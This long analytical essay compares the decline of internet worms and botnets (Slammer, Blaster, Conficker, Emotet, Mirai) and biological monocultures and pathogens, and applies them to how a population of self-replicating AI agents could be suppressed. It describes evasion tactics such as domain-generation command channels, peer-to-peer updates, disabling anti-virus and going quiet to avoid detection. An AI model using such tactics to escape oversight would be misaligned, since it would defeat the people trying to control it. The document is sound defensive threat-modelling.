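One response to Blaster was another worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), which appeared a week later, on 18 August 2003. It entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It had to scan for vulnerable machines, as Blaster did, and it caused considerable damage of its own. The number of machines scanning for the flaw had been falling for days but rose again when Welchia arrived. Paxson states that most infections attributed to Blaster were Welchia infections.

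A machine that Welchia had cleaned of Blaster was still running an unauthorized self-replicating program and still flooding the network. Welchia also makes the record harder to interpret, because a fall in Blaster infections may only mean that Welchia had replaced it.

Paxson estimated that the alarm over Blaster led people to remove 80% of the active infections by an older worm, CodeRedII, presumably because those who finally checked and patched their machines fixed everything they found. Worms had affected each other since 2001, when CodeRedII disabled the original Code Red on machines it took over and Nimda entered through back doors that CodeRedII had left.

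### What the worms did to themselves

Some of the declines happened without defenders' help. Code Red was programmed to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, then stop spreading and attack the White House website from the 20th. Most of the infected machines stopped spreading it on schedule, in the last hour before midnight UTC on 19 July 2001. Defenders did defeat the attack on the website. The worm's code contained the site's numerical address, so the White House moved the site to another address and the attack traffic did not reach it.

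Some machines had wrong clocks, so their copies of the worm kept spreading after the stop date of the 20th. Paxson points out that one such machine was enough to restart the worm when the next month began. It infected about 275,000 machines on 1 August, a quarter fewer than in July. Moore and colleagues attribute the difference to patching.

CodeRedII was designed to stop on 1 October 2001, and it did. With its competitor gone, the original Code Red recovered. *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001), a November summary of measurements by the security company Arbor Networks, described CodeRedII as dead and Code Red as a growing plague. IT World Canada's *Nimda, Code Red still crawling, threatening the Net* covered the same measurements but reported a growing pool of "Code Red 2" infections, probably confusing CodeRedII with the second version of Code Red. Somebody later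 released CodeRedII again with an end date in October 2003, and then once more in January 2004. More than two years after the patch, enough machines were still unpatched to make this worthwhile.

Slammer slowed its own growth by congesting the networks it spread through. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. After about three minutes its copies were sending 55 million probes a second, and many networks could carry no more, so new copies competed with old ones for the same connections. This slowed the worm only after it had infected much of what it could reach, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of vulnerable machines. Mistakes in its random number generator also limited each copy to some of the internet's addresses, but this gave little protection because different copies covered different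 addresses.

A worm that runs out of targets stops spreading, but its existing copies remain. Slammer's numbers fell because people disconnected, restarted and patched the infected servers. Witty's fell mainly because the worm destroyed the machines it ran on. After every 20,000 packets it sent, each copy overwrote a randomly chosen piece of the hard disk, and eventually the machine crashed. Half of the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the disk damage and partly to prompt filtering and clean-up. In *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) suspected that the count of 12,000 infected machines was too low, because some failed before sending enough traffic to be noticed.

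Blaster is the clearest case of defenders causing a worm's decline, because it had no set date to stop spreading and did not disable its hosts. Its numbers began to fall within eight hours, as owners patched or disconnected their machines and organisations blocked the traffic. The number of active machines halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days, then levelled off with a small part of the population still active.

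### The copies that remained

The worms stayed on the internet for years at these low levels. In November 2001, eight weeks after Nimda appeared, Song reported about 5 billion infection attempts by it a day. Nimda spread in several ways, so no single patch or filter blocked them all. In slides from February 2005, Paxson described both Nimda and the original Code Red as endemic.

At its peak in August 2003, Blaster was visible from nearly 15,000 addresses in an hour. A year later the highest hourly figure was about 500, roughly 3% of the peak. Most of these machines had not been part of the original outbreak. Even after allowing for computers that change address within their local network, 73% of the networks with infections in 2004 had shown none in 2003. The worm had kept infecting new machines while owners cleaned or retired the old ones.

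At the end of 2005 Microsoft's tool was still removing between 500 and 800 copies of Blaster a day. In Naraine's article, Matthew Braverman of Microsoft suggested that some computers would never receive an update and would remain "eternal carriers". His colleague Jason Garms attributed the daily removals to people who reinstalled Windows from their original discs, which undid the patch and left the machine vulnerable again. Both explanations are probably right, since a reinstalled machine can catch the worm only if other computers still carry it. Sasser followed a similar course, falling from 12th to 18th place in the tool's list of removals during the autumn.

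Slammer has the longest record. *Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) reports 20,000 to 30,000 Slammer source addresses a day in 2003 and 2004, using firewall logs shared by a network of volunteers. In October 2010, the worm still caused some of the most frequent alerts at the edge of the network Liston was monitoring (*Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity*, 2010). He asked volunteers to trace infected machines that month and telephone their owners. Of the 47 machines he saw on more than ten days that month, about 13 seemed to stop sending traffic, and two looked like new infections. The daily number of infected addresses reaching his sensors rose from 54 to 79 over the month.

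The worm lasted so long, even though a restart removed it, because it searched so fast. At 4,000 probes a second, one copy hits any given internet address about once every 12 days, and 140 copies together hit it about once every two hours. An unpatched server that restarted without a filter in front of it would therefore be infected again the same day. Ullrich likewise says that a few surviving copies are enough to infect new machines as they come online.

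In March 2011, most of what remained of Slammer disappeared within three days. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) reports 151 sources on 9 March and 49 on 11 March. Recorded probes fell by 96%, so the machines that vanished must have been among the busiest. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* describes the same drop, from 711 sources on 8 March to 296 on 12 March, and considers several causes. The Japanese earthquake came too late and affected too few of the machines. Microsoft's patches that week did not address the flaw the worm used. A filter at one large provider would not explain simultaneous falls in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain. Nobody established the cause, so the drop cannot be credited to any particular defence.

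About 50 sources a day remained in November 2016, and Ullrich was unsure whether they were infected machines or researchers' scanners. But the security company Check Point detected a large increase in Slammer attacks between 28 November and 4 December that year, aimed at 172 countries. A few machines can produce that much traffic, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of the number of copies. In early 2023 Kristoff monitored about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks and received no Slammer packets. He accepts that copies may survive on private networks or behind filters, but for practical purposes he considers the worm dead. Some filters from 2003 were still blocking port 1434.

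Slammer took up to twenty years to go from suppressed to nearly eliminated, though the worst of the disruption was over within a day or so. This is favourable evidence that fixed replicators can eventually be suppressed, but network telescopes and firewall logs detect only copies that are sending probes. A worm that stopped probing would look suppressed in these records even if all its copies were still in place. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm could infect every vulnerable machine and then go quiet. They estimated that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days to notice the attack and might never have found many of the 75,000 infected machines.

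The worms were also less effective than they could have been. Paxson observed that they usually had botched spreading mechanisms and payloads, and that worm writers ignored faster methods researchers had already published. He thought they wrote worms for fun or as tests, and expected a real contest to begin once worms became profitable. Marc Maiffret, whose company had discovered the flaws behind Code Red and Witty, told Naraine in 2005 that criminals might avoid such worms because a conspicuous outbreak prompts everyone to patch the holes they want to keep using. He thought Microsoft deserved no credit for the quiet year after Sasser.

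Attackers moved away from worms that probed the whole internet at random. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) cites several studies that found a continuing shift towards scans for particular services. Shannon and Moore argued in 2004 that botnets, networks of hijacked computers under remote control, were the greater threat. A worm carried a fixed payload, while a botnet's operator could change what the program did after installing it.

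## What happened when worm authors kept updating their code

Somebody corrected Code Red once, a week after its release, and its copies did not change after that. Conficker was a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008. Its author released five versions in under five months and wrote several of them to get around defenders' latest measures. Conficker spread like the earlier worms, but the machines it infected received commands, as in a botnet. It can serve as a comparison for the worms of 2001 to 2004 because its code changed while people were trying to stop it.

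### Conficker, version by version

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly schedule, because the flaw was well suited to a worm. Conficker A arrived 29 days later. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, a network telescope at the research institute SRI International had been detecting about 3,000 infected machines an hour, most of them infected with older malware. By the morning after Conficker A appeared, it was detecting 115,000. By late December SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million computers had Conficker. In January about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

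To get new instructions from the author, each copy calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them. If the copies had all used one fixed domain name, defenders could have cut them off by seizing it. The author could calculate the list in advance and had to register only one name on it. Researchers soon worked out the calculation too, but they had to block all 250 names every day. Encryption prevented anyone else who registered a name from giving the copies orders.

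Conficker B appeared on 29 December. Version A had downloaded a file from an outside website to look up the geographic location of internet addresses, and the loss of that file may have slowed its spread. Version B carried the file with it. It also switched off popular anti-virus programs, and it could now spread by guessing weak passwords on shared folders and by copying itself onto USB drives. Neither method depended on the flaw that Microsoft had patched, so the worm could now infect patched computers.

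Defenders had recently tried registering domain names in advance against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The security company FireEye did most of the work but ran out of money after about two weeks, and the operators regained control. Against Conficker, Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academic researchers and domain name registries shared the work, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. When this alliance, the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had registered every name on the worm's list for the next ten days.

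Four days later researchers found a revision of version B that could accept updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C followed around the beginning of March. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 names a day across the domains of more than 100 countries, and each copy would try 500 of them. The longer list made updating harder for the worm's author too. If each copy chose its own 500 names, a single registered name would reach only about 1% of copies in a day. But copies of version C could also pass updates directly to one another.

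The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate, and the vast majority did. It mistakenly left a name on the list unregistered on 10 March and again on 17 March. Nearly a million machines updated to version C. On 1 April, when journalists had expected a catastrophe, the group had blocked every name and nothing happened. A week later the author used the direct channel between copies to install version E, which sent spam and advertised fake anti-virus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the software, at $50 to $100 each. Version E deleted itself on 3 May, and the author released nothing after it.

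### The use stopped, but the infections remained

Apart from that month of fake anti-virus sales, nobody is known to have used the botnet for anything large. Members of the Working Group regarded this as their main success. But the Rendon Group notes that the worm's author did not seem to be trying very hard and may have been frightened off by the publicity, so the Working Group may not deserve all the credit.

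Members thought their biggest failure was leaving so many machines infected. A year after the first release, versions A and B were still on between 5 and 13 million computers, and the number was fairly stable. The group had to keep registering domain names, because those copies would have obeyed the author if the blocking had lapsed.

Version C did worse than its predecessors. It was visible from over a million addresses in April 2009, but from only 300,000 to 400,000 in December. This was probably because it arrived only as an update to existing infections and could not enter new machines, so it could not replace the copies it lost. The changes in version C protected the author's control over the worm but reduced its ability to spread.

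Asghari and colleagues followed the infections until September 2014, using logs from the servers to which the Working Group had pointed the registered names. These logs recorded any copy that tried to fetch instructions, even if it was not probing for victims. In most of the 62 countries they studied, infections peaked around the end of 2010, about 20 months after the last update. The researchers think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines by then. Infections in the median country then fell by 37% a year, and nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the outbreak began.

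Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines, but Conficker infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems the worm could infect, so the owners of infected machines were slower than average to replace or upgrade them. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

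Conficker's code did not change after April 2009, so for most of this period it was a non-adapting replicator. It still declined much more slowly than Blaster, which fell to about 3% of its peak within a year. At a decline of 37% a year, Conficker would take about seven and a half years to fall that far. Its earlier updates can probably explain part of the difference, because they had given every copy of version B several ways to spread and the ability to disable the tools that would have removed it.

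### Changed appearance and changed method

A program can evade a signature that is an exact string of bytes by scrambling its own code differently in each copy, so that the copies do the same thing but share few bytes. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that Emotet, a program criminals used to break into Windows computers, changed its code each time it ran, so anti-virus programs that looked for known code could miss a new infection.

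Even when a worm did not change, people needed time to find a suitable string for its signature. Three research systems from 2004 and 2005 automated the search. EarlyBird, which ran for months at the University of California, San Diego, looked for strings that many machines were sending to many others. It produced signatures for every worm known to be active on the university's network and for several still unknown. Autograph looked for strings that recurred in suspicious traffic, and in tests on recorded traffic it identified worms with few false alarms.

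Both systems relied on a stretch of content that all copies shared. Polygraph, the 2005 system, was designed for worms that change their disguise with each infection. Even if the rest of the attack varies, an attack on a given flaw usually has to contain certain short fragments, such as part of the request that the flawed program expects. Polygraph combined several of these fragments into one signature. In tests it recognised most disguised copies and rarely flagged normal traffic. But the fragments depended largely on the flaw and how the worm attacked it, so Polygraph would need a new signature if the worm switched to another flaw.

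A patch blocks a worm regardless of what its code looks like. Ten thousand differently scrambled copies of Conficker A would all fail against a patched computer because they all exploit the same flaw. Version B infected some patched computers because it used a different method. A replicator that changed only its appearance would therefore decline slowly, as in the population models where defenders have patches but no signatures. One that also changed its method could keep growing.

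### Emotet's return after a police takedown

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold access to the computers it had infected, often to gangs that encrypted the victims' files for ransom. Emotet spread mainly through email attachments. The FBI counted about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

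In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took over the several hundred servers that controlled Emotet and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. German police then used this connection to remove the program. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* dates the removal to 25 April. The Conficker Working Group had been unable to get infected machines cleaned, and the police solved that problem for Emotet, at least for machines still in contact with the servers.

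Emotet returned on 14 November, when the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, installed it on computers they already controlled. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries by early March 2022, most of them infected since January. The new version encrypted its traffic differently and collected more information about each victim. The botnet was still smaller than in 2019, when it averaged 40,000 active machines a day.

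The takedown had removed copies of Emotet, but enough of the people who ran it remained free, and they still had the code and partners who could distribute it. A malware operation can also resume after a long absence. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reported that servers belonging to Retadup, a worm, were running again and distributing a different program.

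### Mirai after its source code became public

Conficker and Emotet each had one group in charge of the code, while Mirai had many. Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a list of 62 factory-set usernames and passwords, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracked Mirai from its first scan on 1 August 2016 to the end of February 2017. The botnet infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September.

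On 30 September somebody published Mirai's source code, and other people began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. The operators competed for the same devices, and Mirai removed rival versions from those it took over. Some operators used their botnets to attack one another's servers.

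Most of their changes were to the password list. The change with the largest visible effect came on 26 November, when some versions began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. Within days the number of infected devices reached 600,000. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of the affected routers, soon sent out a patch, and the number fell to about 100,000 by late February. In one Colombian network, infections fell by 98.5% between September and February, probably because the operator took its own action.

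This episode follows the cycle of recovery and response in the population models. The second response was quick because the company could update its customers' routers without their help, which few makers of cheap cameras could do. The changes continued after 2017. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analysed over 32,000 samples and found that worm authors were still adding new ways to break in.

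### Comparing updated malware with the fixed worms

Conficker and Emotet caused trouble for longer than most of the worms of 2001 to 2004, as we would expect if adaptation helps a replicator survive. But updating was not the only difference. Most of the early worms earned their authors nothing, whereas Emotet's operators sold access and Conficker's author probably rented out the botnet. Income pays for new versions and gives operators a reason to keep their malware hidden. Conficker limited its use of each computer and its connection so that owners would not notice, while Slammer was easy to notice because it clogged whole networks.

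The machines that worms attacked had also changed. By 2008 a very large number of computers ran unlicensed copies of Windows, and their users often turned off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues found that, other things being equal, a country with a high rate of unlicensed software had a peak infection rate 5.5 times that of a country with a low rate. The devices Mirai infected often had no practical way to receive a patch. These conditions would have helped a worm with fixed code too.

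Mirai allows a fairer comparison, because its versions started from the same code and competed for the same kinds of device at the same time. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the relative size of each botnet from how often infected devices on one large US provider's network looked up its control servers. By this rough measure, the largest botnet was behind the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that directed traffic for Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The samples of its code showed no sign of change over time. Another botnet, whose operator kept adding passwords, ranked 19th of the 33. So over a few months, frequent updates did not decide which version spread furthest, perhaps because plenty of devices were still open to the original method. Updates matter more once defenders have closed off that method. Conficker's author faced this problem with version B, and anyone updating a population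 of AI agents would face it too.

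## What biology shows about populations without variation

Farmers have grown genetically identical crops for much longer than the few decades malware has existed, and some of those crops faced pests or diseases that kept changing. A population of identical AI agents would be in a similar position, because defenders could keep trying new methods until they found a weakness, which every copy would share. The population would also resemble a virus that cannot mutate, spreading among people who can vaccinate. Biologists have documented both situations, along with a few clones (populations copied from a single ancestor) that have survived for a long time anyway.

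### Potatoes and bananas

Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all plants of one variety have nearly the same genes. By the 1840s many poor families in Ireland depended on a single variety, the Lumper. The mould-like organism *Phytophthora infestans*, which causes late blight, reached Europe in 1845 and destroyed much of the crop. *The early days of late blight* (Birch and Cooke, 2013) reports that almost a million people died in the famine that followed. Poverty and government policy also raised the death toll.

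The blight was genetically uniform too. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* (Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues, 2013) compared the genomes of 11 strains preserved on dried plants in old collections with those of 15 modern strains. It concluded that one genotype, HERB-1, caused the nineteenth-century epidemic and persisted for more than 50 years. According to *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes*, HERB-1 was probably not unusually virulent, and the epidemic was so severe because varieties such as the Lumper were extremely susceptible. An unchanging attacker can do great harm for decades if its victims don't change either.

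In the early twentieth century, breeders began to cross resistance genes from wild relatives into potatoes. During that century another blight strain, US-1, replaced HERB-1 outside Mexico, and none of the modern strains in the comparison matched HERB-1. The resistant potatoes may have driven HERB-1 to extinction. The timing fits, but US-1 could have displaced it for other reasons. Either way, growers gained little because they still had blight.

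Export bananas are even more uniform than potatoes. They have no working seeds, so growers plant offshoots of existing plants. In the first half of the twentieth century the export trade relied on one variety, Gros Michel. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus that enters through the roots and blocks the plant's water vessels, destroyed the plantations. *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* dates the first recognised losses in Central America to 1890. Nothing controlled the disease until growers replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish, a resistant group of varieties, in the 1960s.

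The replacement ended the epidemic on the export plantations, although the strains responsible, known as Race 1, still attack other varieties grown for local markets. The replacement also created another monoculture. Cavendish now supplies over 95% of banana exports, according to *Comparative analysis uncovers the limitations of current molecular detection methods*. Tropical Race 4, a different form of the fungus, kills Cavendish. Scientists first identified it in samples taken in Sumatra in 1992, but *Molecular Diagnostics of Banana Fusarium Wilt Targeting Secreted-in-Xylem Genes* mentions reports of diseased Cavendish plants in Taiwan from nearly 30 years earlier. Tropical Race 4 has since spread through much of Southeast Asia and reached Australia, the Middle East and Mozambique.

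Tropical Race 4 has also reached Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter. Diario Correo (2026), a local newspaper, dates the first case there to September 2025. The authorities confirmed a second in July 2026, according to Espinoza Gutiérrez (2026) in *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*. Both were in the southern province of El Oro. Growers can't simply clear an infected field and replant, because the fungus can stay in the soil for more than 40 years, according to *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4*.

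The Cavendish banana has therefore been vulnerable to a known fungus for about sixty years and still dominates the trade. The fungus travels in soil, water and planting material and has not yet reached most plantations, so the plants' shared weakness does little harm there.

### Mixed rice fields

Growers can reduce the risk by mixing varieties. In Yunnan, in southwestern China, farmers grew a valuable glutinous rice that was susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease, and hybrid rice that resisted it. Zhu and colleagues (*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, 2000) arranged for farmers to plant mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and kept single-variety control plots. In the mixtures, blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe than in the control plots, and those varieties yielded 89% more.

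In a mixed field, most spores from an infected plant land on resistant plants, so each infection leads to fewer new ones. The trial covered whole townships because theory suggested that mixing works better over large areas, where fewer spores blow in from uniform fields nearby. By the end of the second year, the farmers had stopped using fungicides.

ECHOcommunity, a network for people who work in agricultural development, points out that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast. Less disease may also explain only part of the higher yield, because the glutinous plants were taller and caught more light in a mixed field. The 89% applies only to the susceptible varieties, not to the whole harvest. Farmers evidently found the method worthwhile. *Feet of clay* (2007), a post on a crop diversity blog, reports that the area using it grew from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to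 more than 200,000 in 2002.

### Parasites and common clones

Something similar happens in the wild. In the New Zealand freshwater snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, some females reproduce sexually and others produce daughters that are clones of themselves. A parasitic worm sterilises the snails it infects. Worms that can infect the most common clone find the most hosts and leave the most offspring, so the parasite population becomes better at infecting that clone. A rare clone then has an advantage until it becomes common.

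In the 1990s Mark Dybdahl and Curtis Lively followed the snail clones in one New Zealand lake for several years. In their laboratory tests, parasites from the lake infected recently common clones more easily than rare ones. *Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail* cites other work on the same species in which parasites also reduced the success of common genotypes.

*Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population* reports a similar pattern in a different snail in Kenya. Of the snails whose genotype appeared more than once in the sample, 52.4% carried the worm *Schistosoma mansoni*, compared with 19.3% of snails with a unique genotype. The parasite may have specialised on the common clones, but those clones might instead have less natural resistance, or live longer and so have more time to become infected.

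Uniformity makes it easier for an enemy to specialise in attacking a population, but does not guarantee that one will. *A Long Temporal Study of Parasitism in Asexual-Sexual Populations of Carassius gibelio* (Pakosta, Vetešník and Šimková, 2018) followed a fish with both clonal and sexual forms for four years and found that parasites were about equally common in the two.

### Why measles cannot escape its vaccine

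People use vaccines to change the conditions a pathogen must survive in, which is a closer parallel to defenders patching and filtering against a fixed AI agent. Measles is the most useful case because its genes change, but not in ways that help it.

*Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026) puts the virus's error rate at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per site each time it copies its genes. The measles vaccine, licensed in 1963, comes from a virus collected in 1954, yet it still works against every strain in circulation, and two doses protect 97% of people. Influenza has a similarly high mutation rate, but health authorities have to keep updating its vaccine.

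*Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution* (Greaney, Welsh and Bloom, 2021) explains the difference between influenza and measles by where antibodies attach. Most antibodies that block influenza attach to one or a few sites on its surface, so a single mutation can make them ten times less effective. Antibodies that block measles attach to many sites.

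Muñoz-Alía and colleagues grew measles virus with one type of antibody at a time, to find a mutation that escaped each type. They then put these mutations into the virus, singly and in combination, and tested the resulting viruses against blood serum, which contains the full mixture of antibodies. The serum became much less effective only when at least five sites on the main surface protein had changed. Antibodies against a second surface protein could still stop the virus. The changed viruses had also lost the ability to attach to at least one of the two molecules through which measles enters human cells.

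At an error rate of one in 100,000, the chance that five particular sites all change in the same replication is about one in 10²⁵. The virus can't easily collect the changes one by one either, because having only one or two of them gives it almost no advantage against a vaccinated person.

*Constraints on the Genetic and Antigenic Variability of Measles Virus* (Beaty and Lee, 2016) counts 24 genotypes of measles, but immunity to one protects against all of them, so none of this variation counts as adaptation. The immunity also lasts. When measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, the physician Peter Ludwig Panum noticed that old people who had caught it in the previous outbreak, 65 years earlier, did not catch it again.

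HIV, at the other extreme, mutates so fast that a single patient carries many variants. It also inserts its genes into long-lived cells, where neither drugs nor antibodies can reach them. Decades of trials have not produced a licensed vaccine, and the first drugs stopped working within months as resistant variants took over. In the 1990s, doctors solved the problem of drug resistance by giving three drugs together, because a virus would need several mutations at once to escape all three. Measles faces the same obstacle in vaccinated people. Several independent defences can therefore contain even a population that changes quickly.

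### Why measles persists when smallpox is gone

Vaccination ended smallpox, whose last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and rinderpest, a cattle disease last seen in 2001. Both vaccines kept working because the viruses did not change enough to escape them. People and animals that recovered were immune and did not remain carriers. Neither virus could persist out of vaccinators' reach. Smallpox infected only humans, and although rinderpest also infected buffalo and other wild animals, it died out among them once vaccinators had removed it from cattle.

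Smallpox was also easy to find. Patients became most infectious once they had a visible rash, so health workers could find cases and vaccinate the people around each one, even where many others had no protection. Measles spreads much more easily than smallpox, and a person with measles is infectious for about four days before the rash appears, so by the time health workers recognise a case, the patient has often infected others.

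Stored copies of smallpox remained after eradication. In 1978, virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks.

Stopping measles requires vaccinating almost everyone. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. To bring this number below one, which is also the break-even point in the growth equation, 92% to 94% of people must be immune. Two doses protect 97% of those who receive them, so 95% coverage produces about 92% immunity, which is barely enough. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets its target at 95% or more. The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters* (2026) reports that coverage in 2025 was 84% for the first dose and 77% for the second.

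Even incomplete vaccination coverage has greatly reduced measles. According to Gavi's *Measles is making a comeback in some countries* (2026), the disease caused about 37.8 million infections and 769,000 deaths in 2000, and 9.8 million infections and 72,000 deaths in 2025. These are model estimates, because many cases go unreported. Still, 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks in 2025.

Bolivia, Mexico and the United States lost their official status as countries without continuous measles transmission in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026). CNA's *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026) states that the United States had confirmed 6,039 cases that year by 24 November, including nine deaths. Measles came back because fewer people were immune, not because the virus had evolved to escape the vaccine. During the American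 outbreak of 2025, the WHO saw no sign that the vaccine had become less effective.

High average coverage can hide places where the virus still spreads. WHO's South-East Asia region has the highest first-dose coverage of any region, 96%, but had nearly half of all cases in 2025. If 99% of children receive two doses in nine tenths of a country's communities and 59% do in the remaining tenth, average coverage is 95%. A case that would infect 15 people in a population without immunity then infects about 0.6 in the well-protected communities and more than six in the others. Births also keep adding unvaccinated children. About 20.8 million children went unvaccinated in 2025, more than the year before, although the percentage had not changed. New computers that come online without patches similarly give a worm more machines to infect.

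### How a declining population can recover

A pathogen or pest that people have pushed into decline sometimes comes back because a resistant type takes over. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt analysed it in 1995 for a population hit by a sudden change in its environment. As Bell (2017) explains in *Evolutionary Rescue*, the ordinary members die off exponentially while a resistant type, if one exists, multiplies from a few individuals, so the total population falls and then rises in a U shape. For rescue to happen, the resistant type must arise before the population vanishes and must be able to grow under the new conditions. Natural selection can't save a population if even its best type leaves fewer than one successor on average.

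Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, work out how likely this is. Let N₀ be the size of the population when the change occurs, r the fraction by which it shrinks in each generation, u the chance that a new individual carries a rescuing mutation, and s the advantage that the mutation gives. The population produces about N₀u/r such mutants before it dies out. Most of them disappear by bad luck, and each has a chance of about 2(s − r) of founding a lasting line. The probability of rescue by a new mutation is therefore about

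1 − exp[−2N₀u(s − r)/r].

In one simulation, a population of 10,000 shrinks by a third of a percent per generation, and a mutation with a 1% advantage occurs once in a million births. The formula gives a 4% chance of rescue, or 33% if the population starts at 100,000. If no useful mutation can occur (u = 0), the chance is zero at any population size. The formula leaves out resistant individuals that were present before the change. They are the more likely source of rescue if they initially make up a share of the population greater than u/r.

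A long response lag is therefore worse against a population that varies, because the population has time to grow, which makes a resistant individual more likely to appear. Bell thinks population size is the main reason bacteria almost always evolve resistance to antibiotics while resistance to vaccines is rare. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks pathogens while they are still few, but a patient usually takes antibiotics after an infection is established.

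Laboratory experiments support the theory. Bell and Andrew Gonzalez moved hundreds of yeast populations into water so salty that it normally killed them. Some recovered within 25 generations, but only those that had been large enough to contain resistant cells and avoid dying out by chance. In a later experiment, a robot tracked more than 2,000 populations. According to McGill University, where both men worked, the chance of recovery depended on how severe the stress was, how fast it increased and the yeast's previous exposure to it.

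Population size had an equally clear effect in bacteria. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that 3 of 47 small populations survived an antibiotic, compared with 25 of 48 populations that started in a larger volume.

There is less direct evidence from nature. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* gives several reasons, including that a population may recover simply because the original stress has eased. Insects that survive pesticides and bacteria that survive antibiotics are probably the best examples outside the laboratory, since populations without resistance would have collapsed.

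Both the theory and the experiments suggest that introducing weak measures gradually is risky against a population that varies, because partly resistant types can survive long enough to become more resistant. Copies that cannot change at all do not gain resistance during a slow response.

### Clones that have lasted

Several clones have done well for longer than this evidence might suggest. The canine transmissible tumour is a cancer whose living cells pass from dog to dog, mostly during mating. All such tumours descend from the cells of one dog that lived several thousand years ago, and they now occur on every inhabited continent. The cells have accumulated more than a million mutations, but most seem not to have affected the cancer's success.

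The tumour survives partly because its cells at first display few of the markers that a dog's immune system uses to recognise foreign cells. Many dogs eventually fight it off, but usually after it has had time to spread to other dogs, which the first dog's immunity doesn't protect. Vets can cure most cases with a cheap drug. The tumour persists mainly among untreated free-roaming dogs, and it is rare where owners keep their dogs under control.

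Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and moss, appear to have lived without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years, and nobody has confirmed a male. They still vary, with hundreds of species and genomes that contain many genes from bacteria, fungi and plants. Genetic studies suggest that individuals exchange genes in some way. Rotifers can also escape deadly fungi by drying out completely, blowing away in the wind and reviving somewhere else.

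The marbled crayfish is much closer to a population of identical copies. Every individual is female and produces clones of herself. Hobbyists in Germany noticed the species in the 1990s, and people have since released it in many countries. In Madagascar its range grew about a hundredfold between 2007 and 2017. But the species is only a few decades old, so parasites have had little time to specialise in it. Nobody has found a weakness that would let people eradicate it from a whole river system.

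The New Zealand snail is the best comparison, because the same species lives both with and without its specialised parasite, a worm that sterilises it. In the snail's home lakes, the parasite holds back the common clones. In Europe and North America, where the worm is largely absent, the snail is a successful invader. The invading populations are asexual lineages with less genetic variation than the populations at home, according to *Invasive freshwater snails form novel microbial relationships*.

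Uniformity is fatal to a population when an opponent targets a trait that all members share and reaches nearly all of them. The vaccination campaigns against smallpox and rinderpest did both. The measles vaccine targets traits that every strain shares, but in some places vaccinators reach too few children. Tropical Race 4 can kill any Cavendish plant but has reached only some plantations. No enemy of the marbled crayfish has yet targeted a trait that all the crayfish share or reached nearly all of them.

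### Where the parallel with software breaks

Some differences between AI agents and viruses favour defenders. A computer can copy a file exactly and check the result, so the rate of useful mutations in a population of AI agents could be practically zero, lower than in any virus. Defenders can also send a new signature to millions of machines within hours, whereas health workers have to vaccinate each child in person. Identical models may share weaknesses in how they reason as well as in their code, which would give defenders more to target.

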